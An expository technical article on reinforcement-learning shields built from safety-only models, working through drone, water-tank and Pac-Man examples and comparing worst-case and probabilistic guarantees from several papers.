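# Reinforcement learning shields built from a model of only the safety-relevant dynamics

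## What is a shield, and why does it need a model?

In reinforcement learning, a shield restricts or overrides an agent's actions at run time so that a stated safety property holds. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation of the new state and a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns as much reward as it can find. The shield takes no part in this learning. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems behave as specified. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement learning.

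Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and the chosen action, and a reward for each step. The example below is a delivery drone from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025). The state is the drone's cell on a map, the actions are moves to neighbouring cells, wind makes the outcome of a move uncertain, and delivering a parcel earns a reward. The agent starts without the probabilities or the rewards, so it has to learn by trying actions.

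### Why exploration is dangerous

Failed attempts do no harm in a simulator, but *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physical robot's fall can break the machine, damage property or injure a bystander, and a reset can't undo that harm. One response is to build tougher robots. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour and is designed to withstand the wear of exploration and to be easy to repair. This approach works for a 1.2 kg robot in a laboratory arena, but it doesn't help much with a drone flying over a street.

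Subtracting reward for every accident, the more obvious remedy, doesn't guarantee safety, even after training, and the agent has to have accidents before it can learn from the penalty. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, with a one-point penalty for slipping in. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept ending up in the lava throughout training.

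### What counts as a violation

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every violation of such a property can be detected after finitely many steps, at which point no continuation of the run can repair it. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is also one, though less obviously, because a drone that hasn't arrived after 30 minutes has already violated it. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is not a safety property, because however long the drone has been flying, it might still arrive.

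Papers on shields often write these properties in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example G(r ∨ X g). G means "always", X means "at the next step" and ∨ means "or". If r stands for "the way ahead is clear" and g for "the drone is hovering", the formula means that at every step, either the way ahead is clear now or the drone is hovering one step later.

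Standard algorithms translate a safety formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state once the run violates the formula. Combining the automaton with the model of the environment reduces every safety property to the same requirement, "never enter a state marked unsafe". The rest of the construction only has to handle that requirement.

### Before the agent or after it

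A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then passes it on if it is safe and replaces it if it isn't.

The pre-shield leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm, but the algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as input, which versions of several common algorithms do. The post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has already finished training. Its drawback is that it can make it unclear which action earned a reward. If the agent chose east and the shield substituted north, the reward is for going north. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that was executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also discuss two ways to treat the rejected action, either punishing it or giving it the same reward as its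 replacement. In both cases, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### Why the shield has to look ahead

A shield has to keep the agent out of every state from which a crash is no longer avoidable. If it blocked only the actions that cause a crash at the next step, it would often act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to start braking long before the edge, because close to the edge every available action, including braking, sends it over. Finding the states from which a crash is unavoidable requires a model of where each action can lead, where the actions after that can lead, and so on.

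The survey's example places the drone on a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, with wind from the south-west. Steering north from cell 4A takes the drone to 4B or, if the wind blows it off course, to 5B. Steering east takes it to 5A or 5B, which are both buildings. To get a guarantee that holds whatever the wind does, Könighofer and colleagues discard the probabilities and turn the MDP into a two-player game. The drone picks a direction, then an opponent representing the environment picks one of the possible outcomes. This is a safety game, which the agent wins if play never enters an unsafe state.

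The algorithm for solving it runs backwards from the crashes:

- Start with the set of unsafe states.
- Add every state in which, for each action the agent might take, the opponent has some reply that leads into the set.
- Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

Cell 4A joins in the first round, since the opponent can answer both north and east with 5B. To follow the computation to its end, suppose that the building fills column 5 from row A to row D, that the air is otherwise clear, and that the drone can fly only north or east. (Those are the two actions drawn in the survey's worked fragment. A drone free to turn back west might have fewer dangerous cells.) The result looks like this, with the number of the round in which each dangerous cell joins the set:

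| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| **C** | safe | safe | safe | round 1 | building |
| **B** | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| **A** | safe | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |

Cell 4D is safe because a drone there can go north, past the end of the building. Three gusts in a row would carry a drone from 2A through 3B and 4C into 5D, and steering east makes things worse, so 2A is marked unsafe. A fourth round adds no more unsafe cells, so the computation stops. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

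The cells that remain form the winning region. In each of them, the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes all stay inside the region, and the shield allows all such actions and no others. In 1A, for instance, it allows north but blocks east, even though the building is still four columns away, because moving east may land the drone in 2A, which is outside the region.

Such a shield is also as permissive as its model allows, where permissiveness means how many of the actions that are in fact safe the shield lets through. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation, whatever the agent did next. A crude model makes the shield less permissive because it includes outcomes that never occur, and the shield has to guard against them.

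The survey also tests a shield of this type on a grid with a second drone, which the model treats as trying to collide with the agent. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned the delivery task much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

### When some risk is unavoidable

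Worst-case reasoning can forbid a state even when harm is very unlikely. If the wind displaces the drone on 5% of moves, the three gusts that make 2A dangerous have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but the shield still forbids the cell. In some environments, every state is dangerous in this sense. Sensors and motors occasionally fail, and if the model allows them to fail at any moment, the agent has no safe action.

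The probabilistic version keeps the MDP's probabilities and asks how small the agent could make the risk if, from here on, it cared about nothing else. Write x(s, h) for the minimal probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is not unsafe and no steps remain. Otherwise

x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′. The sum for one particular action is the risk of that action. The shield compares it with a risk threshold ε, the highest probability of a violation at which it still allows an action.

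On the same grid, with a 5% chance of displacement and a horizon of 20 steps, we can again calculate the risks by working backwards. The best move in both 4C and 4B is north, with a risk of 0.05 in 4C and 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975 in 4B. The same calculation gives about 0.14 in 4A. For a drone in 3A, going north carries a risk of about 0.007 and going east about 0.14. With ε = 0.05, the shield allows north and blocks east, although the worst-case shield would have kept the drone out of 3A altogether. In 4A every action exceeds the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback, such as allowing only the least risky action or ordering the drone to land.

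The finite horizon matters because an event with a tiny probability at every step almost surely happens if the run never ends. An unlimited horizon would therefore push the shield most of the way back to worst-case reasoning. Designers tend to set the horizon to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

Könighofer and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on a larger windy grid. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The drone learned faster and earned higher reward with the two shields that allowed some risk than with no shield or the zero-risk shield, which sent it on a long detour around the building.

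However, the threshold applies to each decision separately, so it does not bound the risk of the whole run. The survey gives the example of an agent that makes four moves, each a choice between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. If the limit is 10%, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose the harmless action at every later move. An agent that takes the risky action all four times runs a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

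Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield, however clever its rule, can both keep every agent within an overall risk limit and avoid interfering with any agent that already respects it. In their counterexample, the agent is sent to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers an action that leads to certain disaster. Under a limit of 50%, an agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states is acceptable. But a shield follows a single run, which doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other state, so it can't distinguish this agent from one that takes the fatal action in both. Worst-case shields don't have this problem, so when a paper describes a probabilistic shield as "safe", it is worth checking which kind of guarantee the word refers to.

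### What the model can leave out

The grid calculation didn't use the parcel, so the table would be the same with one parcel or ten, and wherever the customer lived. A planner that also maximised reward would have to account for those details, which would add many states. Ten parcels, each delivered or not, would turn 36 cells into 36 × 2¹⁰ = 36,864 states.

Könighofer and colleagues observe that a shield's model needs only the features relevant to safety, which is what makes shields practical. For the drone, they suggest dropping the temperature and the goal position. This smaller model is called the safety model, while the full model covers the complete environment, including everything the reward depends on. The task dynamics are the parts that affect reward but are left out of the safety model. The learning algorithm handles them by trial and error, as it would without a shield. *Safe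 Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), whose tests included the arcade game Pac-Man, used safety models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models.

Pranger and Könighofer warn that building the safety model can take considerable effort. Their software also asks the user for an observation map, a function that takes the full state and returns the part the shield uses. Information the map discards has no effect on which actions the shield blocks. Shielding methods usually assume that the designer already has the safety-relevant dynamics, which is seldom true in practice according to Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

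A designer therefore needs to know which features can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and what happens if the choice is wrong. According to the survey, the guarantee is relative to the model, and a shield cannot protect against a hazard that the model fails to capture. For example, temperature is probably irrelevant to collisions for a drone in mild weather. But if cold weakens the motors so that gusts displace the drone more often, the 5% in the calculation above is too low, and the shield will keep allowing moves that it should block.

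## How can worst-case bounds on a hazard be enough to build a shield?

The worst-case shield in the drone example needed only a list of the moves the wind could cause, not the 5% chance of a gust. For many hazards, a designer can write such a list from a few limits on what can happen, without data on how often each outcome occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this with a hot water tank, an example small enough to work through in full.

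A valve lets water into a 100-litre tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second. Frequent switching wears out the valve, so each setting has to last at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know. The agent controls the valve, and its task is to learn which levels keep energy use low and hold the water there.

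### Two automata

The observation map, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an observer function, turns each full state into a label for the shield. For the tank, the label gives the water level and leaves out everything else, such as the water temperature or the heater's power draw.

The designer then writes an abstraction automaton, which describes how the tank's water level can change. It has 100 states, one for each one-litre band of the level, plus an error state. Every second it reads the valve setting and the level. With the valve open, the level can rise by 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0 = 2 litres in that second. With the valve closed, it can fall by up to 1 litre. A change outside these limits, such as a jump from 50 to 53 litres in one second, sends the automaton to its error state.

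An automaton is an abstraction of an MDP if no run that the MDP can produce leads to the automaton's error state. Such an automaton is an over-approximation because it accepts every run the MDP can produce and may accept others. It can be finite even if the MDP has infinitely many states, as this one does because the water level varies continuously.

A separate specification automaton describes what the tank is supposed to do. It has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve has been open or closed for one second, two seconds, or three or more. It enters its own error state if the valve switches too early, or if the level drops below 1 litre or rises above 99. (The limits leave a litre to spare at each end.)

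### The game and its winning region

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two automata into a safety game between the environment and the agent. Each game state consists of one state from each automaton. In each round, the environment picks a label, the agent picks an action, and both automata move. The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state. If the abstraction automaton reaches its error state first, the agent wins outright, which matters if the real tank ever exceeds its limits.

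Six states times 100 gives 600 pairs. One more state represents all the losing outcomes and another represents all the outright wins, for a total of 602. The backward computation from the drone example then finds the winning region W.

The shield keeps track of the current game state g. When it receives a label l, it allows the actions

λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ(g, l, a) is the game state that follows. Pre-shields and post-shields both use this set. All the planning happens before training starts, so at run time the shield only has to look up the answer.

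### Why the valve has to stay shut above 93 litres

Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres a second come in and nobody draws any water, so the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. From 93 litres it reaches 99, which is just within the limit. From any higher level it could go over, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93.

Closing the valve also commits the agent for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 × 1 = 3 litres. From 4 litres the level can fall to 1, which is still acceptable. From 3 litres it could fall to 0 before the agent could reopen the valve. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

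The agent can also leave the valve as it is, which commits it to only one more second. The same arithmetic gives limits of 99 − 2 = 97 litres for staying open and 1 + 1 = 2 litres for staying closed. Once a setting has lasted its three seconds, the rules are:

| Current setting | The valve may stay as it is if the level is | The valve may switch if the level is |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | at least 2 litres | at most 93 litres |
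| Open | at most 97 litres | at least 4 litres |

If a closed valve lets the level fall below 2 litres, the shield opens it and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. While 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out every second, the level doesn't rise, so the shield keeps the valve open.

Between 4 and 93 litres, the shield enforces only the three-second rule, and the agent learns its task within this range. Neither automaton includes probabilities or the relation between water level and heating energy. The designer only had to know that people never draw more than 1 litre a second, not how much they usually draw.

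### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct, meaning that the agent never violates the specification and always has at least one action available. As on the drone's grid, the shield allows only actions that keep the game inside the winning region, W. Every state in W has at least one such action, so the game never leaves W. The game state includes the state of the specification automaton, which follows the real run. That automaton can therefore reach its error state only after the abstraction automaton has reached its own, which happens when the tank does something the designer ruled out.

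They also prove minimal interference, the result mentioned earlier that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation. The proof constructs such an environment from the abstraction automaton by giving equal probability to every outcome the automaton permits. If the shield blocks an action, the environment player can force a violation after it, and because the specification is a safety property, the violation happens within finitely many steps. Every finite sequence of permitted outcomes has positive probability in the constructed environment, so an agent that took the blocked action would have a positive probability of violating the specification whatever it did next. Since the observations so far are also consistent with this environment, any shield that guarantees safety there must block the action.

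Both results depend on the real environment conforming to the abstraction. If the pipe can actually deliver 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 7.5 litres and overflow the tank, even though the shield allows it. The limits also have to hold for every value of the variables that the observation map drops. For example, the model can omit water temperature only if the flow stays within its limits at every temperature.

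An error in the other direction makes the shield more restrictive than necessary, but still safe. If the pipe never delivers more than 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would raise the level to 98.5 at most, but the shield would still forbid it. A designer who is unsure of a limit can therefore choose a cautious value. This is a large part of why worst-case bounds are practical, since a safe upper limit on a flow is usually easier to find than its distribution.

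### What the computation costs

Details that matter only for reward, like the parcels in the drone example, do not make the shield harder to compute. The game would still have 602 states if heating costs also depended on the water temperature and the time of day, because neither automaton includes those two variables. Alshiekh and colleagues call this a major difference between their method and two earlier ones that combined formal guarantees with learning.

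Safety-relevant detail does enlarge the model. If two such tanks shared a pump, a shield would have to consider them together, and the 600 pairs would become 600 × 600 = 360,000. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's tool stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

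The shield and the learner aren't quite separate either. Suppose the agent chooses "close" at 50 litres. The shield overrides the choice if the valve opened one second ago but allows it if the valve opened five seconds ago. An agent that sees only the water level would see the same action have different effects in what looks like the same state. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the learner the shield's state as an extra input. The shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, so any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here, provided that the shield's rule for replacing actions doesn't change over time. For simple requirements such as "never touch a wall", the agent can often do without the extra input, because the shield doesn't need to remember anything.

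### The original experiments

The experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer. The 2017 preprint included the Atari game Seaquest, and the 2018 conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues replaced it with a maze modelled on Pac-Man.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid, visiting coloured regions in order | Hitting walls; staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
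| Robot in a 15×9 grid with an opponent circling the centre | Hitting walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations; best path found in one of four variants |
| Car driving around a block, 480×480 pixels | Hitting walls | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, early switching | Under 1 second | Same final policy, reached much sooner |
| Seaquest | Running out of oxygen; surfacing too early without any rescued divers | Not reported | No violations, no change in learning performance |
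| Pac-Man-style maze, 18×5 | Colliding with the ghost | Under 7 seconds | Cleared the maze from the first episode |

The car example shows that a shield may need little information. The car's shield received only a signal for each side that was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moves 3 pixels and turns at most 7.5 degrees per step, so its tightest circle has a radius of about 23 pixels, and a warning at 60 pixels leaves it enough room to turn away. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

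In the grids, the agent could also submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. This let the agent learn about several actions in a single step. In the 15×9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path, while the variants with a single action or with penalties settled on worse ones. In the 9×9 grid, an agent that faced a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the maximum reward that the shielded agent did.

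For the grids, Alshiekh and colleagues used a precise model of the environment, so the theorem already implied that there would be no collisions, and their absence mainly confirms that the software works. The improvement in learning speed is a more useful finding because no theorem predicts it, though it did not appear in Seaquest. In that game, the agent learned from screen images alone, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator, which a real submarine would need instruments to measure.

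Pranger and Könighofer report an experiment with a much cruder bound. An adversary patrols a grid along a fixed route, and the agent has to reach a goal without being caught. The safety model doesn't include the route and assumes that the adversary always makes the worst move for the agent. The shield allows no risk. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training. The shield guarded against many moves that the real adversary would never have made, but the grid had enough room that this didn't matter. In a narrow corridor, the same assumption might have left the agent with no permitted way through.

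### When the shield can't see the whole state

So far, the shield has always had an accurate reading of the water level. Suppose instead that the gauge sticks at 50 litres just as the valve opens. Ten seconds later, the level could be anywhere from 50 to 70 litres, and a worst-case shield has to choose actions that are safe at every level in that range.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combines shields of this kind with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states the environment could currently be in. After each action, it computes every state that could follow from a member of the set and discards those that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still satisfy the specification from every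 belief support that could result.

The partial model behind this is a graph of possible transitions, with neither probabilities nor rewards. Probabilities turn out to be unnecessary because only the set of possible states determines whether the agent can still guarantee safety, and their relative likelihood makes no difference. If the specification only requires the agent to avoid bad states, the graph may contain transitions that never occur, just as the abstraction automaton may. It must not lack any that do. (The sentence introducing this theorem in the paper has the inclusion backwards, but the formal definition is correct.)

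The requirement is stricter if the agent must also be able to reach a goal, as in the paper's experiments, because the graph then has to contain exactly the real transitions. A transition that doesn't exist could make a dead end look as if it had an exit, and the shield would then let the agent enter it.

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six grid tasks, such as crossing a field of obstacles or evading a moving robot. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes, each of which could contain at most one violation, and also tried removing the shield after the first 1,000. The average numbers of violations across the six tasks were:

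| | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The sudden removal did badly because the agents had relied on the shield and never learned which actions were dangerous. During the gradual removal, the shield was active with decreasing probability, and the agents received a negative reward whenever they took an action it would have blocked. This taught them most of what the shield had been doing. Gradual removal may be good enough where a violation is only a nuisance, but it doesn't guarantee safety, since there were still 5 violations after learning.

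Tracking the set of states the system could be in, called the belief support, takes a lot of computation. A model with only 20 states has more than a million possible belief supports, and the number doubles with each additional state. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce the computation by dividing the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a smaller shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check whether leaving is safe. This let them compute shields for environments about 100 times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle.

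## How is a shield built from a learned model of adversary movement?

Worst-case bounds are enough only if the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues achieved this for a small Pac-Man-style maze with a single ghost. In the original arcade game, several ghosts chase Pac-Man while he collects dots, and they could corner him if they cooperated perfectly. Könighofer (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, notes that a worst-case shield for the original game is not realizable, meaning no shield could meet the requirement, and that the state space is also huge.

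The game's ghosts don't cooperate perfectly, so a shield based on how they usually move can aim to keep risk low rather than eliminate it. *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes such a shield, which takes its probabilities from observations of the ghosts. The conference paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) revises it. The two versions differ in how much risk they allow and in what they guarantee.

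### Arenas and tokens

An arena is a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of places an agent can occupy and E is the set of moves between them. In Pac-Man, the places are the cells of the maze. The learning algorithm controls one agent, the avatar. The other agents are adversaries, meaning anything that moves on its own and that the avatar must avoid, even if it isn't hostile, such as another forklift in a warehouse.

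Each edge has a token that is either active or inactive, and the avatar earns a reward for taking an edge whose token is active. In Pac-Man, each dot is a token that becomes permanently inactive once Pac-Man eats it. Jansen and colleagues also give the example of a driverless taxi that earns a reward once at each pick-up or drop-off point and must keep the probability of a collision below 0.5%.

Tokens let the designer describe the reward separately from the map. A graph without them would need one edge for the first trip down a corridor, which pays, and another for every later trip, which doesn't. Both edges lead to the same place and carry the same danger, so the safety model needs only one of them. (This assumes that collecting a token never changes how the adversaries move.)

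### Estimating how a ghost moves

The next step is to estimate how likely a ghost is to take each exit from a junction. These probabilities may depend on where Pac-Man is, but a maze with 60 open cells has 3,600 combinations of a ghost position and a Pac-Man position, and estimating the probabilities separately for each combination would take a lot of data. Jansen and colleagues therefore group Pac-Man's positions into zones relative to the ghost, such as near and far. Könighofer's version uses only Pac-Man's direction from the ghost (north, south, east or west).

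Formally, each ghost position v has a function that assigns every cell of the maze one of a few colours, and cells with the same colour form a zone. The designer watches the ghost and counts h(e, c), the number of times it took exit e while Pac-Man was in the zone with colour c. The estimated probability of that exit is its share of the total:

B(v, c)(e) = h(e, c) / Σ h(e′, c),

where the sum runs over all the exits e′ from v. Suppose that a ghost reaches a junction 40 times while Pac-Man is to the north, and leaves by the north exit 30 times, the east exit 6 times and the west exit 4 times. The model then gives these exits probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10.

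The researchers collected these counts in small arenas, separately for each ghost, and reused the resulting models in larger ones. This works if the ghost's exact position matters little once the zone is known. They stopped collecting data when more would barely change the estimates. The 2018 preprint suggests using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to limit how much data they need. By that bound, 738 observations of one junction and one zone are enough to be 95% sure that the estimated probability of a given exit is within 0.05 of the true value.

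*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the remaining error by replacing each estimated probability with an interval. The shield can then use the worst value in each interval.

Unlike worst-case bounds, counts can also leave out moves that are possible. If the ghost never took the south exit while the designer was watching, the formula gives that exit a probability of 0, and the shield treats the move as impossible. The water tank's automaton, by contrast, included every change in level that the designer couldn't rule out. Jansen and colleagues mention the softmax function as another way to turn counts into probabilities, which would give every exit at least a small chance.

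The zones are a modelling assumption as well. For example, a ghost that never turns back chooses its exit partly by where it came from, which can't be determined from its position and Pac-Man's zone. According to *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses similar behaviour models, adversaries whose moves depend on the past would require the MDP to be constructed differently, and truly hostile ones may require more information in the behaviour model.

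### The safety model and its size

With a behaviour model for each of m adversaries, the designer can build the safety model for any arena. A state consists of the positions of all m + 1 agents and a marker for whose turn it is, so the set of states is

S = V^(m+1) × {0, …, m}.

When the marker is 0, the avatar chooses an edge and moves along it with certainty. The adversaries then move one after another, each to a random neighbouring place with the probabilities from its behaviour model. All the choices therefore belong to the avatar and all the randomness to the adversaries. In Pac-Man, a state is unsafe if a ghost has caught him. (The preprint also gives edges a length, so there a position includes how far an agent has got along a corridor.)

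Jansen and colleagues call this model the safety-relevant quotient. A quotient model merges all full states for which the observation map gives the same output. Here, those are the states with the same positions and turn, regardless of which dots are left.

For the classic Pac-Man maze, the safety model has roughly 10¹² states and the full model roughly 10⁵⁰. Each dot doubles the number of states in the full model, as each parcel did for the drone, so about 126 dots would account for the difference (2¹²⁶ ≈ 10³⁸). If the designer knew the reward function, a planner could in principle compute the best safe policy from the full model without learning, but this is feasible only for very small arenas.

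### Which actions the shield allows

Write val(a) for the risk of an action a, calculated as for the drone, on the assumption that the avatar acts as safely as possible afterwards. The drone's shield compared this risk with a fixed threshold ε. Jansen and colleagues compare it instead with optval, the smallest val among the available actions. In the conference version, the shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

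where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 4%. Setting δ to 1 leaves only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 blocks nothing.

Unlike a shield with a fixed threshold, this δ-shield needs no fallback, because the safest action always passes the test.

The preprint's rule looks similar but compares probabilities of staying safe. In the same notation, it allows a if

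1 − val(a) ≥ δ · (1 − optval).

The two rules can give very different results for the same δ. With δ = 0.9, the highest risks they allow are:

| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk allowed, 2018 rule | Highest risk allowed, 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 28% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 55% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 91% | 100% |

When the agent has a risk-free action, the 2020 rule blocks every action that carries any risk, however small. In such states it is as strict as a worst-case shield. Heck and colleagues saw this in their experiments. Every environment had a risk-free policy, so the δ-shield allowed no risky choices, whatever the value of δ.

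Once the safest action has a risk of δ or more, the 2020 rule blocks nothing. An avatar with a 10% chance of escape may then choose an action that makes capture certain. The 2018 rule blocks such an action whenever there is any chance of escape. A designer who uses the 2020 rule can deal with this problem by raising δ to 1 in critical states. The shield stores the risks in a lookup table, so changing δ requires no new computation.

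In the experiments, if the avatar stops making progress, a procedure called iterative weakening lowers δ slightly to allow more actions, then restores it once progress resumes. The preprint also proposes identifying sets of actions that lead towards the goal and requiring the shield to allow at least one action from each set. Both methods keep the agent from getting stuck but allow more risk.

### Computing the shield one state at a time

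A model with 10¹² states is still too large to analyse all at once. Jansen and colleagues prove that shielding doesn't change the values val(a), since the shield never removes the safest action. The shield for one state therefore doesn't depend on what it does in other states, so a computer can work on many states in parallel.

For each decision, the software builds only the part of the model that the agents can reach within 10 steps and treats the ghosts separately. The pieces have about a million states each. A model checker, a program that computes the probability that a model satisfies a property, then calculates the risks. The largest maze took 269,426 such computations and five to six hours on a single processor core.

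### Results in Pac-Man and a warehouse

In the Pac-Man experiments, the agent received 10 points for each dot, lost 1 point per step, and gained 500 for clearing the maze or lost 500 for being caught. Each agent trained for 300 episodes. The learning algorithm was a simple one that judged a situation by three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The conference paper reports these averages over the training period, where a win means clearing the maze:

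| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without → with shield | Win rate without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 → 535 | 0.04 → 0.84 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 → 254 | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 61 minutes | −221 → −41 | 0.01 → 0.07 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 332 minutes | −129 → 340 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

With one ghost, the agent lost nearly every game without the shield and won most games with it. With four ghosts, it almost never won either way, though it survived longer with the shield. Since almost every four-ghost game ended with the 500-point penalty, an average score of 340 means that the shielded agent ate at least 84 dots per game before a ghost caught it. The same calculation gives at least 37 for the unshielded agent. Jansen and colleagues say the shielded agent lost because a shield that looks 10 steps ahead can't prevent three or four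 ghosts from slowly surrounding Pac-Man.

The 2018 and 2020 papers report identical win rates and scores for the two largest mazes, with the scores matching to the second decimal. Training is random enough that new runs would almost certainly have given different numbers, so these results probably come from the original experiments with the older rule. For a 9×7 maze with one ghost, the preprint reports a smaller improvement, from 0.08 to 0.52. The 2020 rule's stricter treatment of avoidable risk might explain the difference, but this is hard to check because neither paper reports the value of δ.

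The preprint also reports tests of the trained agents over 10 games per maze. In the four mazes with a single ghost, win rates were between 0.1 and 0.6 without the shield and between 0.8 and 1 with it. Both abstracts also claim that learning with the shield needs orders of magnitude fewer episodes. The tables don't establish this, because 300 episodes are too few to show when the unshielded agent would have caught up.

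The second experiment took place in a simulated warehouse, where the avatar was a forklift that collected packages from shelves and brought them to an exit. It earned 20 points for loading a package and another 20 for delivering it, with the same step cost and the same 500-point bonus and penalty as in Pac-Man. Some corridors were too narrow for two forklifts to pass, and the area near the exit was crowded because every forklift had to go there. Jansen and colleagues computed the shield only for the crossings closest to the exit and varied how many of them it covered:

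| Crossings shielded | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference, so a designer who knows where the conflicts occur can avoid most of the computation. However, an episode ended only when the avatar had delivered everything or collided. A win rate of 0.71 therefore means that about 29% of episodes ended in a collision, whereas the experiments with worst-case shields had no violations. Some of these collisions may have happened at unshielded crossings. Others may reflect errors in the behaviour models, the short horizon or the risk that the shield is designed to allow. The published results don't separate these causes.

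### What the shield guarantees if its model is perfect

If the behaviour models are exactly right and the horizon covers the whole task, the δ-shield guarantees that the safest action is always available and that no single action raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a factor of 1/δ. These factors multiply over successive actions, so the shield doesn't limit the risk that the agent actually runs.

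Suppose an agent is in a one-way corridor with a side exit at every cell. Leaving by the first exit carries a 1% risk of capture, and the risk grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each later exit. With δ = 0.9, the shield lets the agent walk past every exit because each step raises the risk by exactly the permitted factor, and after 44 steps capture is certain.

The preprint made a stronger claim. A user could set a required probability λ of staying safe, and Jansen and colleagues described safety as guaranteed if δ · (1 − optval) was at least λ in every state where the avatar makes a choice. The survey's example of four moves, each with an optional 10% chance of disaster, disproves this. The condition holds there for δ = λ = 0.9, but an agent that takes the risk every time survives only about 66% of its runs.

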